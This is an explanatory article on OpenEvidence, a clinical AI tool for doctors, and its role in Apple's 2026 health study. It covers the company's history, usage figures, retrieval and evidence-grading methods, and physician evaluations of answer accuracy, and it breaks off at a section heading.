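# OpenEvidence and the Apple Health AI Usage Study: a doctors' AI tool answering the public's health questions

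## OpenEvidence before Apple: a free service for doctors

On 15 November 2026 Apple opened the Apple Health AI Usage Study, a research study with an iPhone app (the study app) that answers health questions from the American public. Apple wants up to 200,000 participants, who need no medical training. The medical technology behind the answers comes from OpenEvidence, a US company that had until then worked almost entirely for doctors. In its announcement, Apple describes OpenEvidence as a clinical AI platform "widely used by healthcare professionals". Landi (2026), in *HLTH26*, also names OpenEvidence as the supplier of the clinical AI. Full access to the company's own service is still limited to health professionals, according to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026).

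### What the software does

To a doctor, OpenEvidence looks like a chatbot. The doctor types a question and within seconds gets a written answer with references.

OpenEvidence writes its answers with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that answers questions asked in ordinary language. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. An LLM working alone composes its answer from patterns it picked up in training, and it can produce a fluent but false statement, called a hallucination. OpenEvidence therefore first searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, a step called retrieval, so that the model can write from them. The result is an evidence-grounded answer, with citations that link its statements to the publications that support them. In Healthcare Brew's *OpenEvidence offers ‘ChatGPT for doctors’ and learns only from verified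 medical journals* (2025), Jack Lindeman, a senior vice president at OpenEvidence, describes the same order, in which a search finds the guidelines and papers and the software then adds "a layer of conversational fluency."

Daniel Nadler, the co-founder and chief executive, gave an example in *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*, an early 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors. A dermatologist is treating psoriasis in a patient who also has multiple sclerosis, and needs to know which of two newer families of psoriasis drugs is safer for that patient. The answer may be on page five or six of a 30-page article in a neurology journal that no dermatologist reads, and the title will not mention it. Retrieval is meant to find the passage itself, whereas an ordinary search returns titles, and the citation lets the doctor check the answer against the article.

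Somebody still has to do that checking. In *OpenEvidence*, a review for medical librarians, Philip and Kurian (2026) warmly recommend the service but add that using it properly takes medical expertise. That is a modest condition when all the readers are doctors.

### The founders and the Mayo Clinic

Nadler founded the company with Zachary Ziegler, now its chief technology officer. Contrary Research dates this to 2021, while Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* (2026) and Healthcare Brew give 2022. The service came out in 2023. Nadler had earlier started Kensho, whose software sifted financial data for investment professionals, and sold it to the financial data company S&P Global in 2018. Ziegler was working towards a doctorate in machine learning at Harvard. According to Contrary Research, the two saw that medical professionals, like those Kensho had dealt with in finance, could not keep up with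 what others in their field were publishing. Both also had family reasons. Nadler's grandfather died after a medical error, and Ziegler's brother-in-law had been treated for leukaemia.

Medical knowledge doubles every 73 days, according to a widely repeated estimate. Nadler told Sequoia Capital that this was probably too aggressive, because it counts every publication equally. OpenEvidence's own estimate, which counts only the more influential journals, is that it doubles every five years. Even at that rate, newer treatments have made a good deal of what a mid-career doctor learned at medical school out of date.

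In 2023 OpenEvidence joined Mayo Clinic Platform Accelerate, a programme for young health-technology companies run by the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. The programme gave it access to clinical expertise, which, Contrary Research reports, improved how it structured and found medical information. Nadler says the Mayo Clinic "partly incubated" the company. Mayo later invested in it and is one of many backers, including Google Ventures, Sequoia and Blackstone. Philip and Kurian overstate the tie when they call the service a resource provided by the Mayo Clinic Platform.

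### Doctors first, hospitals later

Companies that sell medical software in the United States usually sell it to hospitals. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Nadler said he decided against this mostly because it takes too long. By his account, a well-connected start-up waits three or four months for a first meeting with a hospital network, then another three for a follow-up, probably with a committee on responsible AI. After a year it has reached its third or fourth meeting, and no doctor has used the product. OpenEvidence instead put a free app, funded by advertising, in the app store and relied on doctors to tell other doctors about it.

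The "open" in the name stands partly for this approach. Nadler mentions the head of a cancer centre in Albany, Georgia, and a doctor in Fairbanks, Alaska, with few specialists nearby; neither could have paid $10,000 or more for a subscription. He told Fierce Healthcare that roughly half of US doctors work in practices of ten or fewer.

The approach also helped OpenEvidence get journal content. Nadler says senior editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine*, who had turned down other AI firms, were already using the app when they approached the company about a partnership. That agreement came in February 2025, followed in June by one with the publisher of *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association.

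Bypassing the committee avoided months of delay, but it also meant the committee did not examine the product, a drawback Nadler does not dwell on. In the early years, the main check on OpenEvidence inside a hospital was the judgement of each doctor who downloaded it.

Hospitals eventually adopted OpenEvidence anyway. PYMNTS's *OpenEvidence Brings Hands-Free Medical AI to 860,000 Clinicians* reports that Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles joined Mount Sinai in New York and Sutter Health in California in deploying the service across the organisation. It runs inside the electronic health record, the software in which staff keep patients' notes. Nurses, pharmacists and therapists got access along with the doctors. All three organisations skipped a pilot phase. OneOncology, a national network of cancer practices, announced a similar integration in 2026.

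On 4 December 2026, less than three weeks after the Apple launch, the trade press reported that the company was offering the same thing to every US health system. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) describes free deployments across whole hospital systems. *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026) adds that the product works with any record system and carries no licence or integration fees. The company had avoided hospital sales but now courts hospitals, though still without charging them.

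OpenEvidence's growth led to a legal fight with a rival, Doximity, an online network for US doctors that has its own AI tools. The companies sued each other amid claims of corporate espionage and harassment. Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* that they settled in October 2026. OpenEvidence has also withdrawn from the EU and the United Kingdom, according to Stenlund (2026) in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, a Swedish article that draws on the *Financial Times*.

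### How many doctors use it

A great many do, but the published figures count different things and nearly all of them come from the company.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 300,000–400,000 a month | People who "touch" the system; over 200,000 of them log in and ask questions | Nadler, to Sequoia Capital |
| June 2025 | 50,000 a month | Newly registered US clinicians | Contrary Research |
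| June 2025 | Over 40% of US physicians | Use, at no stated frequency | Contrary Research |
| December 2025 | About 18 million in the month | "Clinical consultations" | Nadler, to Fierce Healthcare |
| January 2026 | More than 40% of US physicians | Daily use, "on average" | Company, in Fierce Healthcare |
| 2026, after January | 860,000 | Licensed and verified US clinicians | PYMNTS |
| 2026, after January | Over 1 million a day | Clinical questions | PYMNTS |
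| October 2026 | Over 42 million in one month | Questions answered | Company, in Stenlund |
| October 2026 | Nearly two thirds of US doctors | Use, at no stated frequency | Stenlund |

The 860,000 figure appears to count registered users whose credentials OpenEvidence has checked. It covers "clinicians", a wider group than doctors, so dividing it by the country's million or so doctors would not give the share of doctors who have registered. The number of active users is smaller and less clearly defined. In the 2025 interview, Nadler said 10 to 25 per cent of doctors used the service, depending on whether the total includes everyone with a licence or only those in practice. A few months later the share was "over 40%", and by January 2026 the same figure was given for doctors using it "daily, on average". The company may well have grown that fast, but that phrase could mean several things.

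Eighteen million consultations in December 2025 come to about 580,000 a day. If 40 per cent of a million doctors used the service every day, each asked about one and a half questions, assuming nurses, pharmacists and students asked none. That is possible, but it suggests that very many people use the service lightly or that "daily user" is defined generously. The question counts are more reliable, and they rise steeply, from 18 million in a month to 42 million within a year, provided that a "consultation" and a "question" are the same unit. Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenEvidence* gives a figure between the two, 30 million questions in a month.

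Other figures are less consistent. Philip and Kurian repeat a company claim that some 25,000 US doctors had signed up every month since the launch in 2023. But Nadler put the number of doctors using the service in early 2024 at a thousand at most. Massachusetts Medical Society's *MMS Corporate Supporter* page, which presents OpenEvidence as a sponsor, describes it as trusted by "millions" of verified professionals, more than the whole US medical profession.

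In July 2026 OpenEvidence (2026) publicised a study from Stanford and Harvard in which physicians chose its service over all other AI chatbots combined. The company calls the study independent, but the summary cited here is the company's own. The finding concerns OpenEvidence's share among AI tools and does not measure how many doctors use such tools or how often.

### Who gets in

New users must give a National Provider Identifier (NPI), the number that the US government issues to people and organisations that provide health care. Anyone can look up a doctor's NPI in a public register. Healthcare Brew reports that OpenEvidence therefore also checks identity against other information, such as medical school records or a state medical licence. A person who passes is a verified clinician and can use the service free. US medical students can get access with their school credentials, according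 to Philip and Kurian.

It is less clear what unverified visitors could do, and their access seems to have varied. In early 2025, between a third and a half of the monthly visitors Nadler counted did not log in and ask questions, so some part of the site was open to them. In November 2025, Healthcare Brew reported that patients could not use the service. A year later, ABC News wrote of "full access" for professionals, which does not rule out limited access for other people. None of these accounts gives a number of free questions.

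### Patients before the Apple study

OpenEvidence's text was reaching patients through their doctors well before November 2026. From December 2024, the service could draft handouts that explain a condition and instructions for care at home. The doctor asked for this material, could read it first, and decided whether to pass it on.

The company also made one offer directly to patients. On an undated page, *for Patients & Caregivers*, OpenEvidence gave breast cancer patients in the United States and their caregivers free and unlimited questions. "Unlimited" suggests that other visitors without credentials faced a limit. The company promised to add other groups of patients over time and invited requests. It made the offer on the condition that patients talk to their doctor before using the service, because it had built the service to support physicians, "not circumvent them", but it had no obvious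 way to enforce this.

A small trial at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) will test a more cautious version. *Accuracy and Effect of Prescribed Generative AI Patient Education Module* describes OpenEvidence CareConnect, an LLM with retrieval that gives breast cancer patients information about their disease and general health. The researchers plan to enroll 35 participants. The first five, all with cancer that has spread, will test the tool's safety. The researchers will then randomly assign the other 30 to get access immediately or after three months, and compare the two groups' experiences. They will also assess the accuracy of the answers and whether the tool changes how patients communicate with their care team. The trial was not yet accepting patients when UCSF listed it, so the listing has no results.

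OpenEvidence has a web address that begins with the word "patients", but its front page is the one for doctors, where OpenEvidence offers free use to verified US health professionals. The same address carried the company's July 2025 funding announcement, in which OpenEvidence quotes Nadler on building "an AI copilot for clinicians". Neither page mentions a service for patients or explains the name, so the address alone doesn't show that OpenEvidence once had a consumer service.

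Nadler's other remarks from 2025 and early 2026 also describe patients as benefiting through better-informed doctors. He went furthest in January 2026, when he asked investors to imagine "every patient and their GP" as the front door to a set of specialist AIs, though this still paired the patient with a doctor. Travis Zack, the chief medical officer, was plainest, telling Healthcare Brew in November 2025 that the service was for health professionals. AI was already cutting doctors out, he said, and "We don't want to contribute to that." He said diagnosis and the likely course of treatment were matters for physician and patient.

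Apple launched the study one year and one day after that article appeared. OpenEvidence's own service remains closed to the public, and Apple says the study app is not meant to diagnose or treat anyone. But a lay user (a person without medical training who asks about their own health or a relative's) can now put a question to OpenEvidence's technology with no clinician involved, which is close to what Zack said the company did not want. Apple's announcement quotes nobody from OpenEvidence on the change. In it, Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at UCSF, supports the change, arguing that patients arrive better prepared when they and their doctors use versions of the same trustworthy tools. The breast cancer page told patients to see the doctor before asking OpenEvidence, whereas study participants can get an answer first and are advised to consult a clinician about health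 concerns or to verify what they have read.

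## How OpenEvidence builds an answer from medical research

Anyone who wants to verify an answer, whether a doctor or a participant in Apple's study, has to start from its citations. How useful those citations are depends on how the software found the sources and used them to write the answer. OpenEvidence has disclosed little more than an outline of that process. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Nadler said that about half a dozen models pass tasks to each other, most of them small and specialised in jobs such as retrieval and ranking. He withheld the details as trade secrets, and outsiders have trouble filling them in. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian who could not access the tool to assess its sources or the precision of its search because she has no NPI.

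In July 2025, the investment firm Kleiner Perkins promoted OpenEvidence with a typical question: which second-line drug best fits a patient with diabetes, chronic kidney disease and heart failure? A second-line drug is one that a doctor turns to when the first treatment is not enough. This section uses the question to illustrate each step. The details of the example are invented and are not a guide to treatment.

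### The question

The software first checks whether the question is medical. If a user asks for a poem about medicine, it replies that the request is outside the scope of OpenEvidence, according to a second 2026 review titled *OpenEvidence*.

Since September 2026, verified clinicians have also had access to three models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. Osler, the default, answers in about five seconds. Sackett searches more deeply, for questions that depend on the weight of the evidence, and Snow searches the literature at length before producing a report. The company says all three meet the same standard of accuracy and differ only in reasoning time and search depth. But a deeper search presumably finds evidence that a five-second one misses, so doctors shouldn't assume that the default answer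 draws on everything relevant.

How the software handles the question's wording can only be inferred. Systems of this kind often rewrite a question into several searches, which would suit the example because it covers three diseases with largely separate literatures. Rewriting can't supply facts that the doctor left out, though, and Philip and Kurian warn that an answer's accuracy depends on how clear and specific the question is. The example doesn't say how well the kidneys still work, what type of heart failure the patient has or which drug came first, and any of these could change the answer.

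### What the search can reach

OpenEvidence searches its own collection of documents rather than the public internet. Nadler says the company began with material it could use freely, mainly publications from two federal agencies, the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By February 2025 the collection held 35 million peer-reviewed publications, according to Contrary Research. That is close to the size of PubMed, the US government's index of medical literature, which UBC Wiki lists among OpenEvidence's sources. PubMed mostly offers abstracts, the short summaries of research articles, so OpenEvidence probably has only the abstract for many of the 35 million publications.

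OpenEvidence also licenses the full text of some important journals. OpenEvidence (2025) announced that its agreement with the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) covers everything the journal and four sister publications have published since 1990. Aguilar (2025) reported in *OpenEvidence's new JAMA deal & Medicare's DC tech party* that the *JAMA* agreement covers the full text of the American Medical Association's 13 journals. In 2026 the publisher Wiley licensed a broad portfolio to OpenEvidence that includes the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, according to Cochrane, the research network that produces the database. A systematic review gathers and weighs all the studies on one question, so the software doesn't have to do this in seconds.

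OpenEvidence covers cancer especially well. Fierce Healthcare lists among its sources guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of cancer centres, and guidelines and flowcharts from the American Society of Clinical Oncology. Another is OncoKB, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's database of what particular tumour mutations mean for treatment.

Springer Nature joined in August 2026. Its announcement, *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (2026), describes content that physicians can "retrieve and cite" during patient care. It is unclear from this wording whether the study app, whose users are mostly not physicians, can use the same content.

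An abstract normally gives a trial's main result, while the full article also covers which patients the researchers excluded, how particular groups fared and what side effects they had. In the example, the most useful study might be a heart failure trial in which some participants also had diabetes and kidney disease. The abstract might not mention those participants, and a search limited to abstracts would then be unlikely to pick that trial.

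The licences still leave gaps, however many famous partners the company has. In *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*, a report from a 2026 conference on medical publishing, Nobes, Sanders and colleagues ask how anyone can be confident that the summaries represent the full evidence when the company doesn't have access to every journal.

### Training and retrieval

Press accounts often describe the licensed content as training data. Medical Economics ran the headline "Clinical AI platform to be trained on 30 years of NEJM archives". Healthcare Brew wrote in its headline that OpenEvidence "learns only from verified medical journals", but in the article Zack gives the company's founding idea as "information retrieval". Training and retrieval are different operations, and the difference affects what a citation can prove.

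A model is trained before anyone asks it a question. Developers feed it text and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. Nadler compares the result to a JPEG, a compressed image file that discards some of the original's detail. On its own, a trained model can't consult the articles it learned from or reliably trace a statement back to one of them. Retrieval happens after the doctor asks a question, and the doctor can follow a link to the text the model used. That text can be very recent, because Wiley's content feed updates within a day of publication, according to R&D World. Developers don't need to retrain the model for the search to use new articles.

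OpenEvidence and Wiley, as well as journalists, have contributed to the confusion over whether the service is trained on medical literature or retrieves it. Nadler told Sequoia Capital that it was "trained on the full text" of NEJM, while his company said in its announcement that the content was provided "to inform answers". A Wiley executive, Jarrett, described OpenEvidence to R&D World as essentially a retrieval system. But in a statement in Information Today, Wiley referred to both specialised models trained on peer-reviewed literature and answers grounded in sources that a physician can check.

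OpenEvidence most likely does both. Nadler says the company trained its small retrieval and ranking models only on peer-reviewed literature, but he is vaguer about the model that writes the prose. The second 2026 review treats the claims about training data as unverified.

Nadler also draws too strong a conclusion from the training. He argues that because the models were trained only on peer-reviewed work, the service is "never going to be at risk" of surfacing anything else. It may well avoid the health blogs he complains about, but a model trained only on good journals can still attribute a true finding about one drug to another.

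### Finding and choosing the passages

OpenEvidence has not described its search method in detail, but most current AI search systems work in roughly the same way. They cut articles into passages and convert each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. They convert the question too, and pick out the passages whose lists are closest to it. A passage on "impaired renal function" can match a question about kidney disease even though they have no words in common. A ranking model then compares each candidate more closely with the question and keeps the best matches. The company confirms that it has retrieval and ranking models, but the rest of this description is inferred from how others build such systems.

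OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?* explains three labels in the reference list. "Highly Relevant" means that the company's proprietary algorithm rated the evidence as directly usable for the question. "Top Journal" refers to where the research was published, and "New Research" means it was published within the past year. A doctor can learn from the labels what kind of source was cited, but not which other papers the software evaluated and left out. The last two labels also give little information about the study itself, since a small, inconclusive trial published last month in a prestigious journal would get both.

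The labels fit what outside researchers found in the answers. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. Most were to recent work in high-impact journals. The ranking may favour such work, or the collection may contain more of it.

A missed study is the hardest failure to notice at this stage. If the search finds the diabetes trials and the kidney trials but misses the heart failure trial in which one of the candidate drugs did harm, the answer could recommend that drug. A doctor who checked every citation would find nothing wrong, because each cited paper would be real and would support its sentence.

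Sometimes there is no study to find. Baldwin, Dinh and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Answered with Evidence*, ran questions from physicians and researchers through two other systems that search the medical literature. An answer passed if the retrieved text directly addressed the question and the answer stayed within that text. The first system, called System, passed on 44.6 per cent of 2,972 questions. The second, Perplexity restricted to academic publications, passed on 21.3 per cent of a subset of 1,739. The answers that failed included some that kept faithfully to related research when nothing addressed the exact question, so not all of them were wrong. An LLM judged the answers, and the researchers work for Atropos Health, which sells an alternative source of evidence, so they have an interest in showing that published research falls short. Both systems have probably improved since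 2025, but better software can't retrieve a trial that nobody has run, and there may be few trials in patients with exactly these three diseases.

### EvidenceGrade and the weight of a study

Once the software has found relevant passages, it has to weigh them. OpenEvidence (2026) acknowledged in its announcement of EvidenceGrade on 10 July 2026 that AI summaries of several sources tend to obscure differences in quality. A large randomised trial, in which chance determines who gets which treatment, and a small observational study, in which researchers only record what happened to patients, can appear in the same paragraph with the same kind of footnote. EvidenceGrade, the company's remedy, displays a letter showing the strength of the published evidence behind an answer.

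Nadler explained in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* that the software checks whether the question is suitable for grading, then scores all the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance. OpenEvidence trained the model to weigh the strength of the study designs, the consistency and precision of the results, and how directly the evidence applies to the question.

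| Grade | What the evidence rests on |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable designs for the question: randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-conducted studies that follow patients over time, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest numbers of patients or observational evidence on a treatment question |
| C | Narrative reviews or expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations |
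| D | Case reports, laboratory or animal research, or reasoning from how a drug works |
| U | No grade possible |

An A grade, then, does not always mean a randomised trial. A D grade does not stop the software from answering, although Contrary Research reported in a 2025 profile that the service declined to answer when the research was inconclusive.

EvidenceGrade's name recalls GRADE, a framework for judging medical evidence that more than 100 organisations endorse. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains that users first define the exact question, the population, the treatments to compare and the outcomes that matter most. They then estimate the effect on each outcome, ideally from a systematic review. EvidenceGrade works in seconds from the search results. *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE*, by the rival vendor iatroX, suggests "GRADE-inspired" as a more defensible description, which seems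 fair. OpenEvidence calls the feature a starting point and a complement to traditional reviews. Neither its announcement nor Nadler's account gives figures for how often the letter grades match human reviewers' judgements.

In the example, the answer might claim that a drug keeps patients with heart failure out of hospital and that it remains safe when the kidneys are badly damaged. Several large trials could support the first claim, while the second rests on one small observational study. A single grade of A for the whole answer would then mislead about safety, where the patient is most at risk. In his account, Nadler does not explain how the software handles claims of such different strength. The grade will also be too high if the search missed an unfavourable trial, because the software can only score what it retrieved.

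Nobes and colleagues ask whether ranking guidelines, systematic reviews and large trials highest risks devaluing "real-world" evidence, which comes from ordinary care. This may be the only evidence available for patients with several diseases.

A good grade also doesn't show whether the answer reports the evidence properly. Trip Database's *From GRADE to AskTrip* (2026) makes this point in support of a competing product, which scores the answer separately from the evidence. An answer based on sound evidence can still be incomplete or overconfident, and a careful writer can make good use of weak evidence.

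### Writing the answer and attaching the citations

In a typical retrieval system, the writing model receives the question, the chosen passages, and instructions to use only those passages. Condensing several papers into a paragraph can easily introduce errors. The model may drop a condition, such as by reporting a benefit found in one type of heart failure as a benefit in heart failure generally. It may also present an association as cause and effect, or combine findings from two trials into a claim that neither supports.

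Retrieving research does not guarantee a more accurate answer. For the 2025 study *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, experts evaluated medical retrieval systems stage by stage. The study found that conventional retrieval lowered the factual accuracy of responses by up to 6.0 percentage points and the completeness of statements by up to 5.3. Accuracy was lower when the model cited irrelevant passages, and completeness was lower when supporting evidence was missing or the model had not cited it. The researchers then rewrote the search queries and filtered out poor passages. In a small blinded test on 40 dermatology cases, clinicians rated the improved system's leading diagnoses as appropriate more often. The study did not test OpenEvidence.

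Nadler says OpenEvidence has let users click through from an answer to its sources since early 2023. Jarrett says it shows the quote, chart or snippet from the original with a live link. It is less clear whether the model marks its source as it writes each sentence, as some systems do, or writes first and then looks for a matching passage, as others do. The second method makes it easier to cite a paper that is on the right subject but doesn't contain the claim.

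A citation can point to a paper that does not exist, give the wrong details, or point to a real paper that does not support the sentence. OpenEvidence does well at avoiding the first two errors. Lotan and colleagues confirmed no fabricated references among the 4,979, and found attribution errors in three abstracts. In *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability*, a test on eye medicine, OpenEvidence was the only system whose citations were all accurate and complete. Physicians in Feng, Patel and colleagues' *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) also rated its sources above those of three general-purpose models.

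Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the cited papers support the sentences in the answers. A doctor could check, but there were about 33 citations per prompt in their study, and hardly any doctor with a patient waiting will open that many papers.

The available rates of unsupported citations for other systems vary widely. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that an LLM writes above the search results, on 3,611 health questions. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7 per cent of the statements that carried a citation. Of all statements, 20.8 per cent were factual claims with no citation. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

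*Evidotes*, an experimental system that adds research findings and personal accounts to health posts from online forums, did much better. Its designers built it around quotations, and their 2026 evaluation found that 96.7 per cent of 621 quotes were faithful to the source. Only three of 293 claims had no matching quote. But a faithful quote does not always fully support the claim above it. An evaluator checked 50 claims and found that individual quoted sources directly supported 43. Five of the other seven combined information from several sources.

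OpenEvidence is more like *Evidotes* than Google because it shows excerpts. It also searches a restricted collection, while Google draws on the open web. Its rate of unsupported citations is therefore probably well below Google's, though this is a guess based on its design. Even a low rate would not show that the answers are right. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well the sources supported an overview's statements and how accurate the overview was by physicians' standards.

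### When the patient is unlike the people in the trial

An answer can pass every citation check and still be wrong for the patient. The patient in the example has three illnesses, and Baldwin and colleagues point out that researchers often exclude people with several illnesses from trials. The best diabetes trial may have excluded anyone with advanced kidney disease. The statement "The drug lowered the risk of death" would then describe a strong trial correctly and have a citation that supports it, but it would not help this patient. EvidenceGrade is supposed to account for how directly the evidence applies, but it can do so only if the question describes the patient well enough and the software has the trial's entry criteria, which are usually in the full text.

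How well an answer fits medical guidelines can also depend on where the patient lives. In *Promise or Precaution*, an exploratory study, eleven clinicians in six countries searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions and rated the results. They found that answers to searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than answers to searches from other countries, even though every query named the clinician's institution and location.

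## How accurate the answers are when clinicians judge them

A physician who reads an answer can catch mistakes that a citation check misses. In June 2026, two groups of researchers each published a study in which physicians judged OpenEvidence's answers against those of general-purpose LLMs, without knowing which system had written which answer. OpenEvidence came first on every measure in one study and behind all three general-purpose models in the other.

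### Questions from OpenEvidence's own users

Feng and colleagues obtained the favourable result by comparing OpenEvidence with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, all three with web search switched on.

The questions came from more than seven million queries that physicians submitted to OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026. The sample included 100 from each of 36 specialties, and half contained information about a patient. It excluded follow-up questions, queries in other languages and tasks such as translation. Claude Opus 4.6 then reworded each question slightly to remove identifying details. At least one rating was given to 620 questions. One was how soon after childbirth to repeat a blood sugar test in a patient with prediabetes, and another was what size separates a lung nodule from a mass.

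The evaluators were 149 practising US physicians from 36 states, and each judged questions from their own specialty. They saw answers from two of the four systems side by side, in identical formatting and random order, with the systems' names hidden. Two thirds saw only the text, while the rest also saw the citations. Feng and colleagues based their main result on the text-only group because the choice and style of citations can reveal which system wrote an answer.

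The physicians compared the answers on accuracy, usefulness for good care, authority of sources, ease of verification and completeness. On each point they could rate one answer somewhat or much better, or choose "about equal".

### Wins minus losses

A system's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, so it can range from −100 to +100. Suppose physicians compare its answers with another system's 20 times, and prefer its answer in nine, the other answer in four and neither in seven. It has won 45 per cent and lost 20 per cent, so it scores +25. Twelve wins, seven losses and one tie would also give +25.

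| Measure | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | −19.4 | −13.7 | +3.5 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −22.1 | −14.1 | −2.7 |
| Ease of verification | +26.2 | −18.0 | −8.6 | +0.5 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | −30.2 | −3.8 | +3.1 |

OpenEvidence has a clear lead, but its score of +24.7 is based on which answers physicians preferred. The better of two poor answers still counts as a win, so the score does not give an error rate or mean that OpenEvidence's answers were 25 per cent more accurate. Across both groups of physicians, OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5 on accuracy in 45.0 per cent of comparisons, lost in 14.7 per cent and tied in about 40 per cent. It won 40.6 per cent of comparisons against Gemini and 38.1 per cent against Claude.

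Longer answers tended to score higher. All four systems scored above zero for accuracy when they gave the longer answer of the pair. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter one 83 per cent of the time, which probably explains part of its poor results. Length accounts for only part of OpenEvidence's lead, because OpenEvidence scored +35.9 for accuracy with the longer answer and still scored +17.2 with the shorter, whereas each general model fell below −20 with the shorter.

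Familiarity may also have helped OpenEvidence, because a regular user could recognise its style without seeing its name. Its accuracy score was +33.8 among physicians with OpenEvidence accounts and +22.6 among those without, and its usefulness scores were +41.2 and +28.7. The two groups gave it nearly the same score for source quality. Physicians without accounts still preferred OpenEvidence on all five measures, so familiarity can't explain the whole result.

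A more basic limit is that the study had no answer key, so "accuracy" means accuracy in the opinion of a specialist who typically spent about two minutes on a pair of answers. One question was what percentage of patients in a particular rectal cancer trial had a certain stage of disease, a figure few cancer specialists will know by heart. The text-only group rated the quality of the sources without seeing the citations. Physicians who judged the same pair agreed on ease of verification little more than chance would predict.

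A registered study, *OpenEvidence safety and comparative efficacy of four LLMs in clinical practice*, has a stricter design. Doctors in training state a conclusion based on OpenEvidence's answer, then look up the question in a standard resource such as PubMed and state their final conclusion.

### OpenEvidence's part in the study

OpenEvidence supplied the questions, drew up the data collection plan with two of the researchers, emailed the invitations and paid the physicians who took part. None of the authors is affiliated with the company. They fixed the statistical plan in advance, and Feng ran the analysis without knowing which system was which. They also published the questions, answers and ratings, so anyone can repeat the calculations.

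The recruitment is harder for outsiders to repeat. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2 per cent) completed the evaluation. Physicians who answer an AI company's email may think better of AI than their colleagues do, but the systems' names were hidden, which limits how far that could favour one system over another.

The choice of questions matters more. Feng and colleagues write that the result is not very surprising, because OpenEvidence has tuned its service for these users and their questions. They also tried 187 questions from HealthBench, a public set of health conversations that OpenAI built for testing LLMs. OpenEvidence still came first, but its accuracy score fell to +14.1.

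OpenEvidence had a reason to want the study. Palmer (2026) reported in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that the company approached the researchers three days after the unfavourable paper came out. The researchers released their own paper less than two weeks later.

### The "Stanford-Harvard" study in the July press release

The study that OpenEvidence publicised in July 2026 is separate, with different authors, questions and methods. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) first released it as *First, do NOHARM* and updated it in July 2026.

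NOHARM is mostly about the harm that AI advice could do. Wu and colleagues started from 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a Stanford specialist for advice, and made ten variants of each. Panels of three physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by whether the benefit outweighed the harm. An LLM then matched each system's advice to those ratings.

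Four clinical tools were tested through direct software access: OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. Palmer reports that their advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9 to 5.4 per cent of cases, compared with 8.9 to 24.6 per cent for the general models. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37 per cent. More than four in five severe errors were omissions, where a system failed to recommend something the patient needed.

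This is good evidence for specialised tools. In one respect it is better than the June paper's evidence, because the cases came from neither OpenEvidence nor a chatbot. It gives no reason to prefer OpenEvidence to its direct rivals, since the differences among the four tools were not statistically significant. Doximity's head of medical AI, Mullie (2026), still claimed first place for Doximity in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*.

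OpenEvidence's headline, that physicians chose it "over every other AI chatbot combined", comes from a smaller part of NOHARM, a randomised trial of how physicians work with AI. In the trial, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with a chat window running GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. According to OpenEvidence, physicians used its service in 22.3 per cent of the 202 free-choice responses and all other "external" AI in 19.8 per cent, or about 45 responses compared with 40.

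The word "external" appears in the text of the release but not in the headline. It excludes the GPT-5.4 window, which physicians could also use in the free-choice cases. Wu and colleagues counted 222 cases, handled by 72 physicians, in which the physician sent at least one message in that window. Each physician was assigned GPT-5.4 for only two cases, so assigned cases make up at most 144 of the 222. The other 78 or more were free-choice cases, unless some physicians broke the ban on AI in the first part of the trial. That is at least 39 per cent of the 202 responses, well above OpenEvidence's share.

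So the headline does not follow from the data. Physicians may have used GPT-5.4 only because the researchers gave it to them, but it is still an AI chatbot. The release also ends by claiming that independent studies show more American doctors use OpenEvidence than all other AI platforms combined. A trial of 101 volunteers recruited through social media and hospital mailing lists can't support that claim, and the number of doctors who use a tool doesn't show how accurate its answers are.

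### The study that put general models ahead

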